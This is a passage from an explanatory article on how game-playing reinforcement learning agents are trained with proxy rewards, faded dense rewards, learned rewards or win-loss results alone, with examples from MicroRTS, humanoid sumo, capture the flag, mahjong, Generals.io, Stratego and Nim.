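Here *a* and *l* are the player's army and land, *a′* and *l′* are the opponent's, and "clip" limits each fraction to between -1 and 1. A player with 20% more army and 10% more land has a potential of about 0.23. Increasing an army lead beyond 60% or a land lead beyond 30% doesn't raise the potential further, so it never exceeds 0.6, compared with 1 for a win.

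For the first 1,500 training iterations, the shaped runs were behind the win-loss runs on average, possibly because training began with the two generals only a few cells apart, so a quick capture could win and material hardly mattered. From 2,500 to 6,000 iterations, every shaped run was ahead of the win-loss run with the same random seed. At 5,000 iterations, the shaped agents won 75% of their games against the win-loss agents.

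By 10,000 iterations that figure had fallen to 65% on average. Two of the four pairs were nearly level, but in the other two the shaped run still led by 152 and 219 Elo points. Based on the theorem, we would expect the lead to shrink if both kinds of run were approaching equally good play. But with only four pairs, two of which still had large gaps, the experiment can't show that the runs would become equally strong.

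Straka and colleagues' final agent, trained without shaping, beat the 2025 agent in 22 of 23 games, and the one loss came from a connection failure. The final agent also had a different network and far more training, so the score is only weak evidence about the effect of shaping.

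## How can training begin with a proxy and end with winning?

Ordinary health and score rewards, unlike potential-based shaping, can change which strategy is best. A designer can still use them early in training, when the agent rarely wins, and reduce their influence later. The designer can train a second agent on the proxy to guide one that learns only from game results, or gradually remove the proxy from a single agent's reward. Software can also adjust the intermediate rewards according to which ones lead to wins. All of these methods can leave some of the proxy's bias in the finished agent.

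### A guide that learns from the proxy

In action guidance, the method that Huang and Ontañón proposed in 2020, two agents learn from the same matches. The main agent receives only the sparse reward, such as the match result. The auxiliary agent receives a shaped reward, and early in training it makes most of the decisions. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create a policy network and a value function for each agent.
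2. At each step of a match, let the auxiliary agent choose the action with probability ε, and the main agent otherwise.
3. After a batch of play, update both agents from the same actions. The auxiliary agent's update uses the shaped reward, and the main agent's uses the sparse one.
4. Keep ε at 0.95 for a fixed period, then lower it steadily, usually to 0.

The main agent therefore has to learn from actions that it mostly did not choose. To correct for this, the algorithm computes a ratio for each action,

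$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{main}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that chose the action. If the auxiliary agent attacks with probability 0.5 in some situation and the main agent would do so with probability 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. A successful attack then changes the main agent less than it would if the main agent often attacked in that situation.

An exact correction for a whole match multiplies the ratios for all its actions, which makes the updates extremely noisy. A hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred of 1.1 to about 14,000. Huang and Ontañón instead use one ratio per action and limit the effect of ratios outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1, which makes the updates steadier but no longer exact.

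#### Results in MicroRTS

Huang and Ontañón tested the method on the three MicroRTS tasks described earlier, with ten random seeds per method. In the full-match task, the shaped reward gave 5 points for a win and 7 for each combat unit produced, so producing one combat unit earned more than winning. It also gave points for harvesting, attacking and moving closer to the enemy base.

They tried a short handover and a long one. In the short one, ε stayed at 0.95 for 800,000 steps and then fell to 0 over the next million. In the long one, ε stayed at 0.95 for 2 million steps and fell to 0 over the next 7 million. In a third version, ε fell only to 0.5, so the auxiliary agent kept making half the decisions. They also tested each version with the rule mentioned earlier, which skips an agent's update when a batch contains none of its reward. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

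| Training method | Full match, from -1 to +1 | Combat units produced |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | -0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Shaped reward only | 0.08 ± 0.17 | 9.57 ± 0.30 |
| Short handover | -0.06 ± 0.04 | 2.95 ± 4.48 |
| Short handover, skipping updates | -0.05 ± 0.03 | 9.48 ± 0.51 |
| Long handover | 0.11 ± 0.35 | 8.31 ± 2.62 |
| Long handover, skipping updates | 0.52 ± 0.35 | 6.96 ± 4.04 |
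| Auxiliary agent keeps half the decisions | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 9.67 ± 0.17 |
| Same, skipping updates | 0.30 ± 0.42 | 9.36 ± 0.35 |

The best result in full matches, 0.52, would be a 76% win rate if there were no draws. The opponent was weak. It chose actions at random, but attacking, harvesting and returning resources were five times as likely as other actions. Huang and Ontañón left stronger opponents for future work.

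The standard deviation of 0.35 is also large, so some of the ten runs must have scored far below the average. Without the skipping rule, which helped in some settings and hurt in others, the long handover scored only 0.11, hardly better than the shaped reward alone. The experiment shows that action guidance can work where the win-loss reward fails, but not that it does so reliably.

The short handover failed in full matches with or without the skipping rule. Once the auxiliary agent stops choosing actions, an agent that hasn't learned to win faces the original problem of finding a first win. A harder task probably needs a longer handover, as Huang and Ontañón suggest.

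#### What the guide passes on

The main agent never receives the shaped reward, so it has no direct incentive to collect it. In recorded matches, one agent trained on the shaped reward had built workers, barracks and combat units but still hadn't won after 6,000 time steps, while an agent trained with action guidance was about to win at step 440. With the long handover and the skipping rule, the main agent almost always learned to attack early with its workers, which is an efficient way to beat a random opponent. Agents trained on the shaped reward learned a variety of strategies, probably because many strategies earned similar shaped rewards.

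In the production task, agents trained on the shaped reward harvested all the resources before producing any combat units. Huang and Ontañón think this happened because points for harvesting were easy to find. With the short handover and the skipping rule, the main agent learned to harvest and produce units at the same time. In the recorded examples, it had three combat units by step 890, while the agent trained on the shaped reward took until step 1,410. In a real match, the earlier units could defend the base against an early attack. The two methods' average scores, 9.48 and 9.57, don't reflect this difference because the score counts units regardless of when the agent produces them.

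With the long handover and the skipping rule, however, the main agent also harvested everything first, although it never received a point for harvesting. It must have learned this from the experience that the auxiliary agent provided. While ε is 0.95, the main agent chooses only one action in 20, and its chance of choosing ten in a row is about one in 10 trillion. It can hardly ever test a different plan, so it mostly learns which parts of the auxiliary agent's play lead to the sparse reward.

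A longer handover gives the main agent more chances to find the reward, but it also exposes the agent to more of the auxiliary agent's way of playing, which leaves it less free to find a better strategy. If the handover is too short, the main agent may never find the reward. If the auxiliary agent permanently keeps half the decisions, the finished system still chooses half its actions to collect the shaped reward.

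### Fading the proxy out

A simpler approach is to train one agent and change its reward over time. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* for contests such as sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout, using simulated bodies that were either four-legged "ants" or humanoids. The agents had to learn to walk or stand before they could win, and they failed to learn without a dense reward for these skills.

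The reward at step *t* was

$$r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\, R$$

where $s_t$ is the dense reward, *R* is the reward for the result, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}[t = T]$ is 1 on the last step and 0 before it. The factor α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for the penalty shootout. Agents typically spent only 10–15% of their training with any dense reward.

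The dense reward's weight divided by the result's weight is α/(1 - α), which is 9 when α is 0.9, 1 when α is 0.5, and about 0.1 when α is 0.1. The relative weight of the result therefore changes quickly at first and again near the end, even though α falls at a constant rate.

#### Keeping the dense reward

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents whose reward was the sum of the dense reward and the result throughout training. Agents with the fading reward beat these agents by a clear margin in sumo and the penalty shootout, with 800 games for each measurement, and needed less experience to learn.

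The losing agents' behaviour matched their dense rewards. Sumo wrestlers learned to stand up and move to the centre of the ring. Goalkeepers learned to stand but not to save shots. Kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a goalkeeper trained with the fading reward could easily stop them.

The numbers for humanoid sumo help explain this. A humanoid received 5 points per step for standing, before penalties for effort, impacts and distance from the centre. A win was worth 1,000 points, while a loss or a draw cost 1,000. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Bansal and colleagues used, a humanoid that stands for 500 steps and then draws gets

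$$5 \times \frac{1 - 0.995^{500}}{1 - 0.995} - 1000 \times 0.995^{500} \approx 837$$

If the agent could instead settle the match immediately, with a probability *p* of winning, its average reward would be 1000(2*p* - 1). Settling would be better only if *p* were above about 92%. Once the standing reward has faded out, a draw is as bad as a loss, so any chance of winning is worth taking.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* offers a more recent comparison.

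A 2025 paper trained drones in simulated two-drone races. Drones trained on a dense reward for flying plus a reward for beating the opponent did no better than drones trained on the dense reward alone, and often lost more races. The paper suggests that the two rewards were difficult to balance. Drones that trained against an opponent and received only a sparse reward did better than both groups. This supports the case against keeping a dense reward, but it doesn't test fading it out, because the most successful drones never had a dense reward.

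#### When to remove it

Later researchers have used almost the same formula. In *CompetEvo* (2024), which also evolves the fighters' bodies, the weight of the dense reward in generation *t* is

$$\kappa = \max\left(\frac{T_t - t}{T_t},\, 0\right)$$

where $T_t$ is the generation at which the designer wants the dense reward to end. From then on, fighters receive only the reward for winning or losing.

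Both schedules depend on the amount of training, not the agent's skill. If the proxy disappears before the agent can win, the agent has no useful signal, as with the short handover in action guidance. A designer could instead lower the proxy's weight only once the win rate reaches a set level, though this would require regular tests against suitable opponents.

Changing the reward also makes the value function out of date, because it has learned to predict returns under the old mixture. Separate value estimates for the proxy and the result would reduce this problem, since the designer could reweight them along with the rewards. RAISocketAI, which won the 2023 MicroRTS competition, has several value estimates and was fine-tuned repeatedly, according to Leenders and colleagues. Such a design would suit a gradual change of reward.

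#### What remains after the proxy is gone

Once α reaches 0, the agent no longer receives the dense reward, but it starts the next phase with the policy that reward produced. If that policy never tries a winning strategy, the agent may not discover that it wins. The agent's opponents can have the same bias. Bansal and colleagues trained agents against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. If those versions are sampled evenly from all of training, 10–15% of the opponents at the end still come from the period with a dense reward.

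The final reward can also contain proxies. In the penalty shootout, a goalkeeper received 1,000 points for a successful defence, another 500 if it had touched the ball, and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. These bonuses did not fade, and Bansal and colleagues added them because they made the defending look more realistic.

Suppose one goalkeeper stops 60% of shots but never earns either bonus. Its average reward is 0.6 × 1,000 - 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. Another stops 45% but earns both bonuses with every save, for an average of 0.45 × 2,000 - 0.55 × 1,000 = 350. Training would favour the second goalkeeper even after the dense reward had gone.

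### Learning the intermediate rewards

Action guidance and fading both require a designer to write a proxy and decide when to remove it. Software can instead adjust the proxy during training, using match results to pick the best version.

#### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play capture the flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player hit by an opponent, or "tagged", drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its own base after a delay.

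The game awards points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own internal reward for each of 13 such events. Training then had two levels:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w(e_t)\right] \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

Here $e_t$ is the event at step *t*, and $w(e_t)$ is the agent's reward for it. At the inner level, reinforcement learning changes the policy to collect more internal reward. At the outer level, an evolutionary process changes the rewards to increase the chance of winning.

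The process trained 30 agents with and against each other. From time to time, the software compared two agents' estimated chances of beating each other. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's policy, internal rewards and learning settings. The software then raised or lowered some of the copied values by 20%, and the agent trained for 1,000 games before any further change. Rewards that led to more wins therefore spread through the population.

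The best rewards changed as the agents improved. Early in training, agents got a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Around the same time, the agents defended their base for longer. A fixed proxy can't change as agents improve, even if it suits beginners.

The finished agents beat strong human players. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. Agents trained on the game's standard points stopped improving before they reached the level of strong humans. Those points included 6 for capturing a flag but no penalty when the opponents captured one, although captures by either team count equally towards the result.

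The full agent also had a different network and trained in a population, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned rewards. Two of the other agents differed only in their rewards. In a test where pairs of agents fetched flags without opponents, the pair with learned rewards scored 23 flags per match and the pair with standard points scored 14. The test measured navigation and cooperation rather than winning, but it suggests the learned rewards made a substantial difference.

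Agents trained only on the match result learned nothing, but this is weaker evidence against the win-loss reward than it seems, because the result was heavily discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 and games of 4,500 steps, the result's weight at the first step was 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Its weight was at least half the full value only in the last five seconds.

The learned rewards still reflected some of the designers' assumptions. Jaderberg and colleagues chose the 13 events and decided which would start with a positive reward and which with a negative one. The initial sizes were random, but a change of 20% can never turn a penalty into a reward. For example, an agent could make its penalty for being tagged very small, but it could not learn to value being tagged as a quick way back to defend its base.

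Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the evolutionary process as greedy. A set of rewards that produces early wins can replace one that would have led to better play after more training. Because the process measures wins against other agents in the population, the rewards may work better against those opponents than against others.

#### Learned rewards for teams

LIIR, a method from 2019, learns a separate reward for each unit in a team without an evolutionary process. Each unit learns its policy from the sum of this learned reward and the team's shared reward. The algorithm adjusts the learned rewards so that the resulting policies collect more of the shared reward.

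Unlike a shared reward, a learned individual reward could distinguish a unit that stood idle from the teammates that won the battle.

LIIR adjusts the individual rewards to increase the shared reward. If the shared reward is the match result, this means producing more wins. If it is SMAC's default reward, the aim also includes more damage and kills, and the individual rewards would inherit every flaw of the default reward, including the incentive to let enemy shields recover.

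#### Predicting the final result in mahjong

Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) learned an intermediate reward from records of human games for Suphx, a Japanese mahjong agent. In Japanese mahjong, four players compete over several rounds, usually 8 to 12 on the online platform Tenhou. Players gain or lose points in each round, and their total scores determine their final ranks.

The round score isn't a good proxy for winning the game, because good players sometimes lose a round on purpose. A player with a large lead in the last round may let someone in third or fourth place win it to protect the lead. The final rank isn't a good training signal either, because it gives every round in a game the same credit, whether the agent played it well or badly.

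Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, Φ, to predict a player's final reward from the rounds so far. It learned from games between top human players on Tenhou, using information such as the latest round score and the accumulated score. The agent's reward for round *k* is the change in the prediction,

$$r_k = \Phi(x^k) - \Phi(x^{k-1})$$

where $x^k$ stands for the information available after round *k*.

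Suppose finishing first is worth 100 points, and Φ predicts 80 for an agent that is leading before the last round. If the agent plays safely and finishes first despite a small loss in the round, it receives 100 − 80 = +20. If it takes a risk, loses heavily and drops to a rank worth 40, it receives 40 − 80 = −40.

To test the predictor, Li and colleagues compared two agents that had started by imitating strong human players and then trained on 1.5 million games each. One was rewarded with round scores and the other with changes in the prediction. In a million test games against weaker agents, the agent trained with the predictor achieved a higher average rank. The agent trained on round scores also improved on its imitation-only starting point, so the round score was still a useful proxy.

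In one example, the agent had a good hand and a big lead in the last round. The version trained on round scores discarded a risky tile to try to win the round. The version with the predictor discarded a safe tile and finished the game in first place.

The final version of Suphx reached a long-term rating of 8.74 on Tenhou, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players. Li and colleagues had added another training technique by then, so the predictor only partly explains this result.

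When Suphx's rewards are added up over a game, the intermediate predictions cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving the last prediction minus the initial one. If the last prediction equals the actual final reward, the total depends only on the game's result and its starting point. But Suphx's reward uses the prediction in place of the actual result, so any error in the last prediction biases what the agent is learning to maximise. Using the actual result for the last round would remove this error.

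Errors in earlier predictions cancel out of the total, but they can still give credit to the wrong round. The predictor learned how games tend to end when humans play the remaining rounds, and Suphx may be better or worse than humans at protecting a lead. The predictor also doesn't account for luck. Li and colleagues point out that winning a round with an excellent starting hand is weak evidence of the agent's skill, so it should bring a smaller reward than winning a difficult round. They proposed using the players' hidden starting hands to measure each round's difficulty.

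## Can an agent learn from wins and losses alone?

Suphx's predictor learned from records of human games. An agent can also learn from its own matches to predict results, and use each change in the prediction as feedback. Agents that learned this way, without any health or score reward, have beaten top human players at Generals.io and Stratego. But they needed other help, such as easy early matches or a very fast simulator. A similar approach fails on larger versions of Nim, a much simpler game.

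### Feedback from a value function

Let $V(s)$ be the agent's estimated chance of winning from state *s*, so that a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. When an action takes the match from *s* to *s′*, the algorithm computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This number is the temporal-difference error. The reward *r* is 0 until the match ends. If γ is 1 and the estimated chance of winning moves from 0.50 to 0.58, the error is 0.58 - 0.50 = 0.08. The algorithm credits the action with 0.08 at once, even if the match lasts another half hour.

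The algorithm also moves $V(s)$ part of the way towards 0.58, from 0.50 to 0.508 with a learning rate of 0.1. Only the last step compares an estimate with a real result, so the value function first becomes accurate for positions near the end of the match. Those positions then provide better targets for the ones before them. This can be slow. If an agent kept its estimates in a table and replayed the same match of 1,800 decisions, one-step corrections would need 1,800 matches before the win affected the estimate for the first decision.

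The error has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward with $V$ as the potential, but the agent learns $V$ from results, whereas a designer has to write a potential by hand.

Match results can also correct a bad value estimate, but not a health reward. For example, an attack might gain 20 health but leave the agent's base undefended. The value function might at first raise its estimate of winning from 0.50 to 0.58, giving the attack a credit of +0.08. If the agent then wins only 40% of matches from such positions, the estimate for them falls towards 0.40 and the attack's credit falls towards -0.10. A health reward still gives the attack 20 points, and losing the match doesn't count against it, although later losses of health would.

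#### How much to trust the estimate

A designer can make the credit for an action depend on the next estimate, on the final result, or on a mixture. The usual formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Take a short match in which the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.58, then to 0.55 and 0.70, after which the match ends. With γ at 1, the first action receives:

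| λ | Credit if the agent wins | Credit if the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | +0.14 | +0.015 |
| 1 | +0.50 | -0.50 |

At λ = 0, the game's result doesn't directly affect the credit given to the first action, so any error in the value estimate becomes an error in that credit. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out, but the first action's credit also includes the effects of every later mistake.

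The best value of λ varies even within one project. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, an agent for the board wargame Stratego. For crediting moves, λ was 0.5 in the full game but 0 in Barrage, a variant with 8 pieces a side instead of 40. Stratego players also arrange their pieces in secret before the first move. Sokota and colleagues trained the agent to do this using the final result directly, which worked better, though they note that this is unusual.

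### How hard is it to predict the winner?

In 2017, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained a network on 800,000 StarCraft II replays to predict which player would win. Its predictions were no better than chance for the first two minutes of a match, and 65% were correct at 15 minutes. If the network were equally confident in every match, 65% accuracy would remove only about 7% of the uncertainty about the winner.

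The network may still have been good. Players on a ranked ladder usually meet opponents of similar skill, and neither can see the whole map, so many matches may be undecided after 15 minutes. Still, the result means that a value function offers little feedback about the opening. If even a good estimate stays near 0.5 for the first two minutes, the errors for decisions in those minutes will be tiny, and the agent will need many matches to distinguish them from noise.

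Win-loss rewards can still teach a network facts that it isn't directly rewarded for knowing. In Generals.io, each player must find the opponent's hidden general. Straka and colleagues trained a network whose only rewards were +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. They then examined the weights that one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each part of the map gets, used for estimating the value of a position. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, this head gave the most weight to the correct 3-by-3 block of cells on 32% of turns, and to that block or an adjacent one on 79%. Random guesses would score 1.6% and 12%. Straka and colleagues chose this head because it showed the pattern, and they don't claim that the agent relies on it to choose moves.

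### Getting the first results

A value function can't help an agent that always loses. The function's estimates settle at zero for every state, so its prediction errors are close to zero too, and the agent has to search for a first win without guidance. Systems have overcome this problem in different ways.

In some games, even untrained agents produce wins and losses to learn from, whereas two untrained StarCraft II agents may produce only timeouts. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro described in 1995, learned by temporal-difference updates from games against itself. Backgammon has no draws, and one side eventually gets all its pieces off the board however badly both play, so every game between two untrained copies produces a win and a loss.

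#### Search in chess and Go

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, adds search. One output of its network suggests moves, and another estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the rules of the game and both outputs to explore continuations. It then trains the network to suggest the moves that the search rated best, which is a more detailed target than the result of the game. The result trains the estimate of winning.

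*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) shows how search corrects a network's mistake, with an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. In one position, White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The network gave the queen move a probability of 16% and a weaker knight move 61%, but the search found the checkmate after examining 15 positions.

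This kind of search needs a program that can calculate exactly what follows from each move. It is much harder to use in a game like StarCraft II, where the player can't see most of the enemy's units and has a vast number of possible actions.

#### Human games in StarCraft II

AlphaStar began by imitating human players. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it then trained in a league with three types of agent. The main agents played against themselves and other members of the league, the league exploiters played against every policy in the pool, and the main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. DeepMind (2019) explains that exploiters were meant to expose the main agent's flaws and did not have to do well against everyone. An agent trained on a win-loss reward can therefore learn different things depending on which opponents it faces.

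AlphaStar is an imperfect test of learning from wins and losses alone. It also imitated human play, and in some matches it received rewards for following a human player's build order, the sequence in which the player constructs buildings and units. The human data gave it complete strategies that random play would hardly ever produce.

Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, came closer to a pure win-loss reward. They extended the earlier agent that chose among short action sequences from expert replays, and replaced the hand-designed rewards with a win-loss reward for matches against the built-in opponents that cheat. Their agent also relied on human knowledge, but through its available actions instead of its reward. Because it could choose "construct this building" as a single action, it could find a first win far more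 easily than the 2017 agents, which had to work out each click and never won.

#### Easier matches in Generals.io

On a full-size Generals.io board, the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, an account of the project that led to both agents described earlier, mentions this difficulty when explaining why the 2025 agent first learned from human games.

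For the 2026 agent, Straka and colleagues changed the starting positions instead. At first the generals were 2 to 6 cells apart, close enough for random moves to capture one fairly often. Training then went through four more stages, with distances of 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and 17–28 cells. The agent advanced to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

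The reward was the same throughout. An agent that learns on a small map may pick up habits that don't suit a large one, but it is rewarded only for winning. With a proxy reward, a designer would also have to worry about whether the agent was pursuing the right goal.

The finished agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. In two months on the public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also won 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the Generals.io community considers the best player of all time. Its training games averaged about 730 turns, so it had to learn from each game's result which decisions were good hundreds of turns earlier.

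Many of those turns made no difference because one side had effectively already won. To find the turns that mattered, Straka and colleagues used the value function to compute the credit for every action in a batch of play, then trained only on the quarter with the largest credit, positive or negative. In a separate comparison, after 24 hours, agents trained on a selection of this kind were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of agents trained on everything. Discarding the other turns left time to play more games, though the agents learned no more from each game.

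#### A smaller test in Heroic

The games company Nordeus trained an agent for its own one-on-one battle game, Heroic – Magic Duel. According to Nordeus' *Learning to play Heroic*, the agent's only reward was +1 or -1. Three policies trained together, and their opponents came from the more recent half of the training history.

The results are more modest than in Generals.io. *Deep RL Agent for a Real-Time Action Strategy Game* (2020) reports that the agent won 64.5% of its matches against a rule-based program but only 37.3% against a program that searched ahead. It won 10 of 20 matches, and later 6 of 10, against a strong human player who had worked on the game as a developer. With only thirty matches, a true win rate anywhere between about 35% and 70% would fit the record. The self-play experiment left out the game's spells, which made the task simpler.

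#### An adjustable opponent in Warcraft III

Another way to get informative results is to handicap the opponent. Voss (2026), in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, reports on an agent that a Reddit user called ToraxXx trained on a single desktop computer and announced in October 2026. During training, the program kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half its matches. The agent won 90% of its matches against the hardest built-in opponent in Warcraft III, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate.

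Each result carries the most information when the win rate is 50%, as the calculation of bits per match showed. Income is also a convenient handicap because the program can change it in small steps, while built-in difficulty levels may jump from too easy to too hard.

Voss doesn't report which reward the Warcraft III agent used. Its inputs included unit health, but an agent can observe health without being rewarded for it. The result is therefore evidence that a single machine can be enough for a strategy game and that adjusting the opponent may help, but it doesn't show whether wins and losses alone were enough.

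### Ataraxos and Stratego

Stratego is a harder test of the win-loss reward. Each player has 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent until they fight, and a player wins by capturing the enemy's flag or leaving the enemy without a legal move. There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange the pieces. The agent Ataraxos received only 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. It received no reward for capturing pieces, although counting captures by rank would be an obvious proxy.

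Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and held first place in the world rankings for over 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15 of their 20 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer played the games over three weeks and knew that the agent would not change its strategy, so he had time to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

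Training took 163 million games, run in one week on 16 graphics processors. Even at the maximum of 1.58 bits per game, the results of these games would contain only about 258 million bits, or 32 megabytes. The whole system cost less than $8,000 to train at 2025 prices. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego agent, used about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that it would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million. It still lost to Niemeijer in a 2023 demonstration. So the newer system's low cost came from learning more per game as well as from a faster simulator.

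#### What Ataraxos needed besides the result

The reward contained no proxy, but Sokota and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for straying too far from random play, because a predictable Stratego player gives away hidden information. They lowered the penalty's weight from 0.05 at the first training iteration to about 0.006 at the thousandth and 0.002 by the end. When they lowered it too quickly, the agent improved fast but then stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit. The agent stayed weak when they lowered it too slowly.

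The penalty gives the agent no information about who is ahead, so it can't mislead the agent in the way a health reward can. But with the penalty, Ataraxos was not maximising its win rate alone.

The designers also put a lot of knowledge into the agent's input, which includes 487 grids. Many of these record past behaviour, such as whether an enemy piece has ever run away from a captain. A piece that ran is probably weaker than a captain, so this information helps the agent predict the result. During training, the agent can learn to ignore a grid that turns out to be useless, which it can't do with a useless reward.

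Online Stratego games end in a draw after 200 moves without a fight. Sokota and colleagues lowered this limit to 100 during training, which produced a stronger agent even for games under the normal rule. They suggest that the shorter limit discouraged dawdling. A designer might instead have added a bonus for attacking, but that could have trained the agent to attack too much.

During play, Ataraxos also searches. It guesses the identities of the hidden pieces, plays out 1,000 short continuations with its own network, and adjusts its choice of move. Search raised its rating by about 120 Elo points, enough to score 67% against the version without search. Even without search, the network beat Niemeijer in Barrage by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. The version with search later beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

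Ataraxos's playing style fits its reward. It accepts an early draw when playing on would lose it points on average, and when it is losing, it stalls and harasses the opponent in ways that some human players consider rude. The 2017 StarCraft II agent that flew its buildings out of reach also avoided losses, but it never learned to win.

The systems in this comparison all learned at least partly from results, and each had a different kind of help:

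| System | Help besides the result |
|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | A game that always produces a winner |
| AlphaZero | The exact rules, for searching ahead |
| AlphaStar | Human replays, rewards for following human build orders and a league of opponents |
| Heroic agent (Nordeus) | A pool of recent opponents |
| Generals.io agent (Straka and colleagues) | Early games with the generals close together |
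| Ataraxos (Sokota and colleagues) | Designed inputs, a penalty for straying from random play and search |

### Why self-play stalls in Nim

Nim is far simpler than any of these games. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A short calculation shows who is winning. Write each heap's size in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, the columns are:

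| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All the counts are even, so the player to move is losing. If the last heap had 2 counters instead of 3, the ones column would contain a single 1, and the player to move would be winning.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim. The agent played well on small boards but could not handle 10 or more heaps, although Zhou and Riis would have expected such a method to handle over 50. On larger boards, its value estimates were no better than guesses, and its suggested moves did not usefully guide the search. Changing the training settings made little difference.

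In most strategy games, a rough estimate of who is ahead is better than none. A player who sees half the map and finds a large army there is probably doing well. In Nim, hiding one heap can make it impossible to tell who is winning. The answer depends on whether each count is odd or even, so an estimate that is nearly right about every heap can be worthless.

Untrained players make mistakes, so the winner of a training game is often not the player who should have won from a given position. In chess or Generals.io, an advantage still makes winning somewhat more likely, and the value function can learn from that tendency. The slightly better estimates lead to better play, which makes later results more reliable. Self-play depends on this cycle, which breaks down in Nim. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier work, in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network guessing on this type of problem.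 Without better estimates, play doesn't improve and the results remain unreliable.

Zhou and Riis attribute the agent's difficulty with Nim mainly to neural networks, which are poor at learning whether a count is odd or even, rather than to the reward. A proxy like unit health would not help either, because the players share the counters and neither has a total to compare with the other's. A potential based on the binary calculation would help a great deal, but a designer would need to know the solution to the game to write it.

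#### Winning without understanding

The Nim experiments also show why a high win rate may be weak evidence of how well an agent plays unfamiliar positions. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every position that can arise. Their example is a board with one heap of 2 counters and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later turn removes exactly one counter, so the first player is then certain to win. An agent can become a champion by memorising this opening move, without being able to judge other positions that might arise on the same board.

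Leela Chess Zero has similar gaps despite its strength. In one game against another program, it missed a checkmate in five moves, and its search still had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions.

A learned value function can thus be wrong about positions that self-play rarely reaches. This error is less harmful than a flawed health reward in one respect, because more matches from those positions could correct it, provided the network can learn from them in that game. Some training matches could start from unusual positions to supply this experience.

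### When are results enough?

An agent needs to see both wins and losses early in training. If random play doesn't produce both, a designer can shorten the map, weaken the opponent or start by training the agent on human games. As the agent improves, its opponents must improve too, so that the results stay uncertain. Self-play usually provides such opponents.

The win or loss must also carry some weight in how the agent values its first decision. This requires a discount factor close to 1, which adds noise, so the agent has to play more matches to average out the noise.

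The number of training games an agent can play depends mostly on the speed of the simulator. Ataraxos finished about 270 training games a second. At one minute per game, its 163 million games would have taken 310 years on one machine, or almost four months on 1,000 machines. Straka and colleagues' simulator advances more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor when the moves are random, about 4,900 times the peak speed of their earlier one. With a commercial game that runs many times more slowly, an agent has far fewer results to learn from, so it is much harder to train without a proxy reward.

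Finally, positions have to contain some clue about who is likely to win that even a player who understands the game badly can use. In most strategy games, unit health is one such clue. A value function can take health as an input and learn from game results how much it matters in each situation, so the agent can benefit from this information without being rewarded for health.
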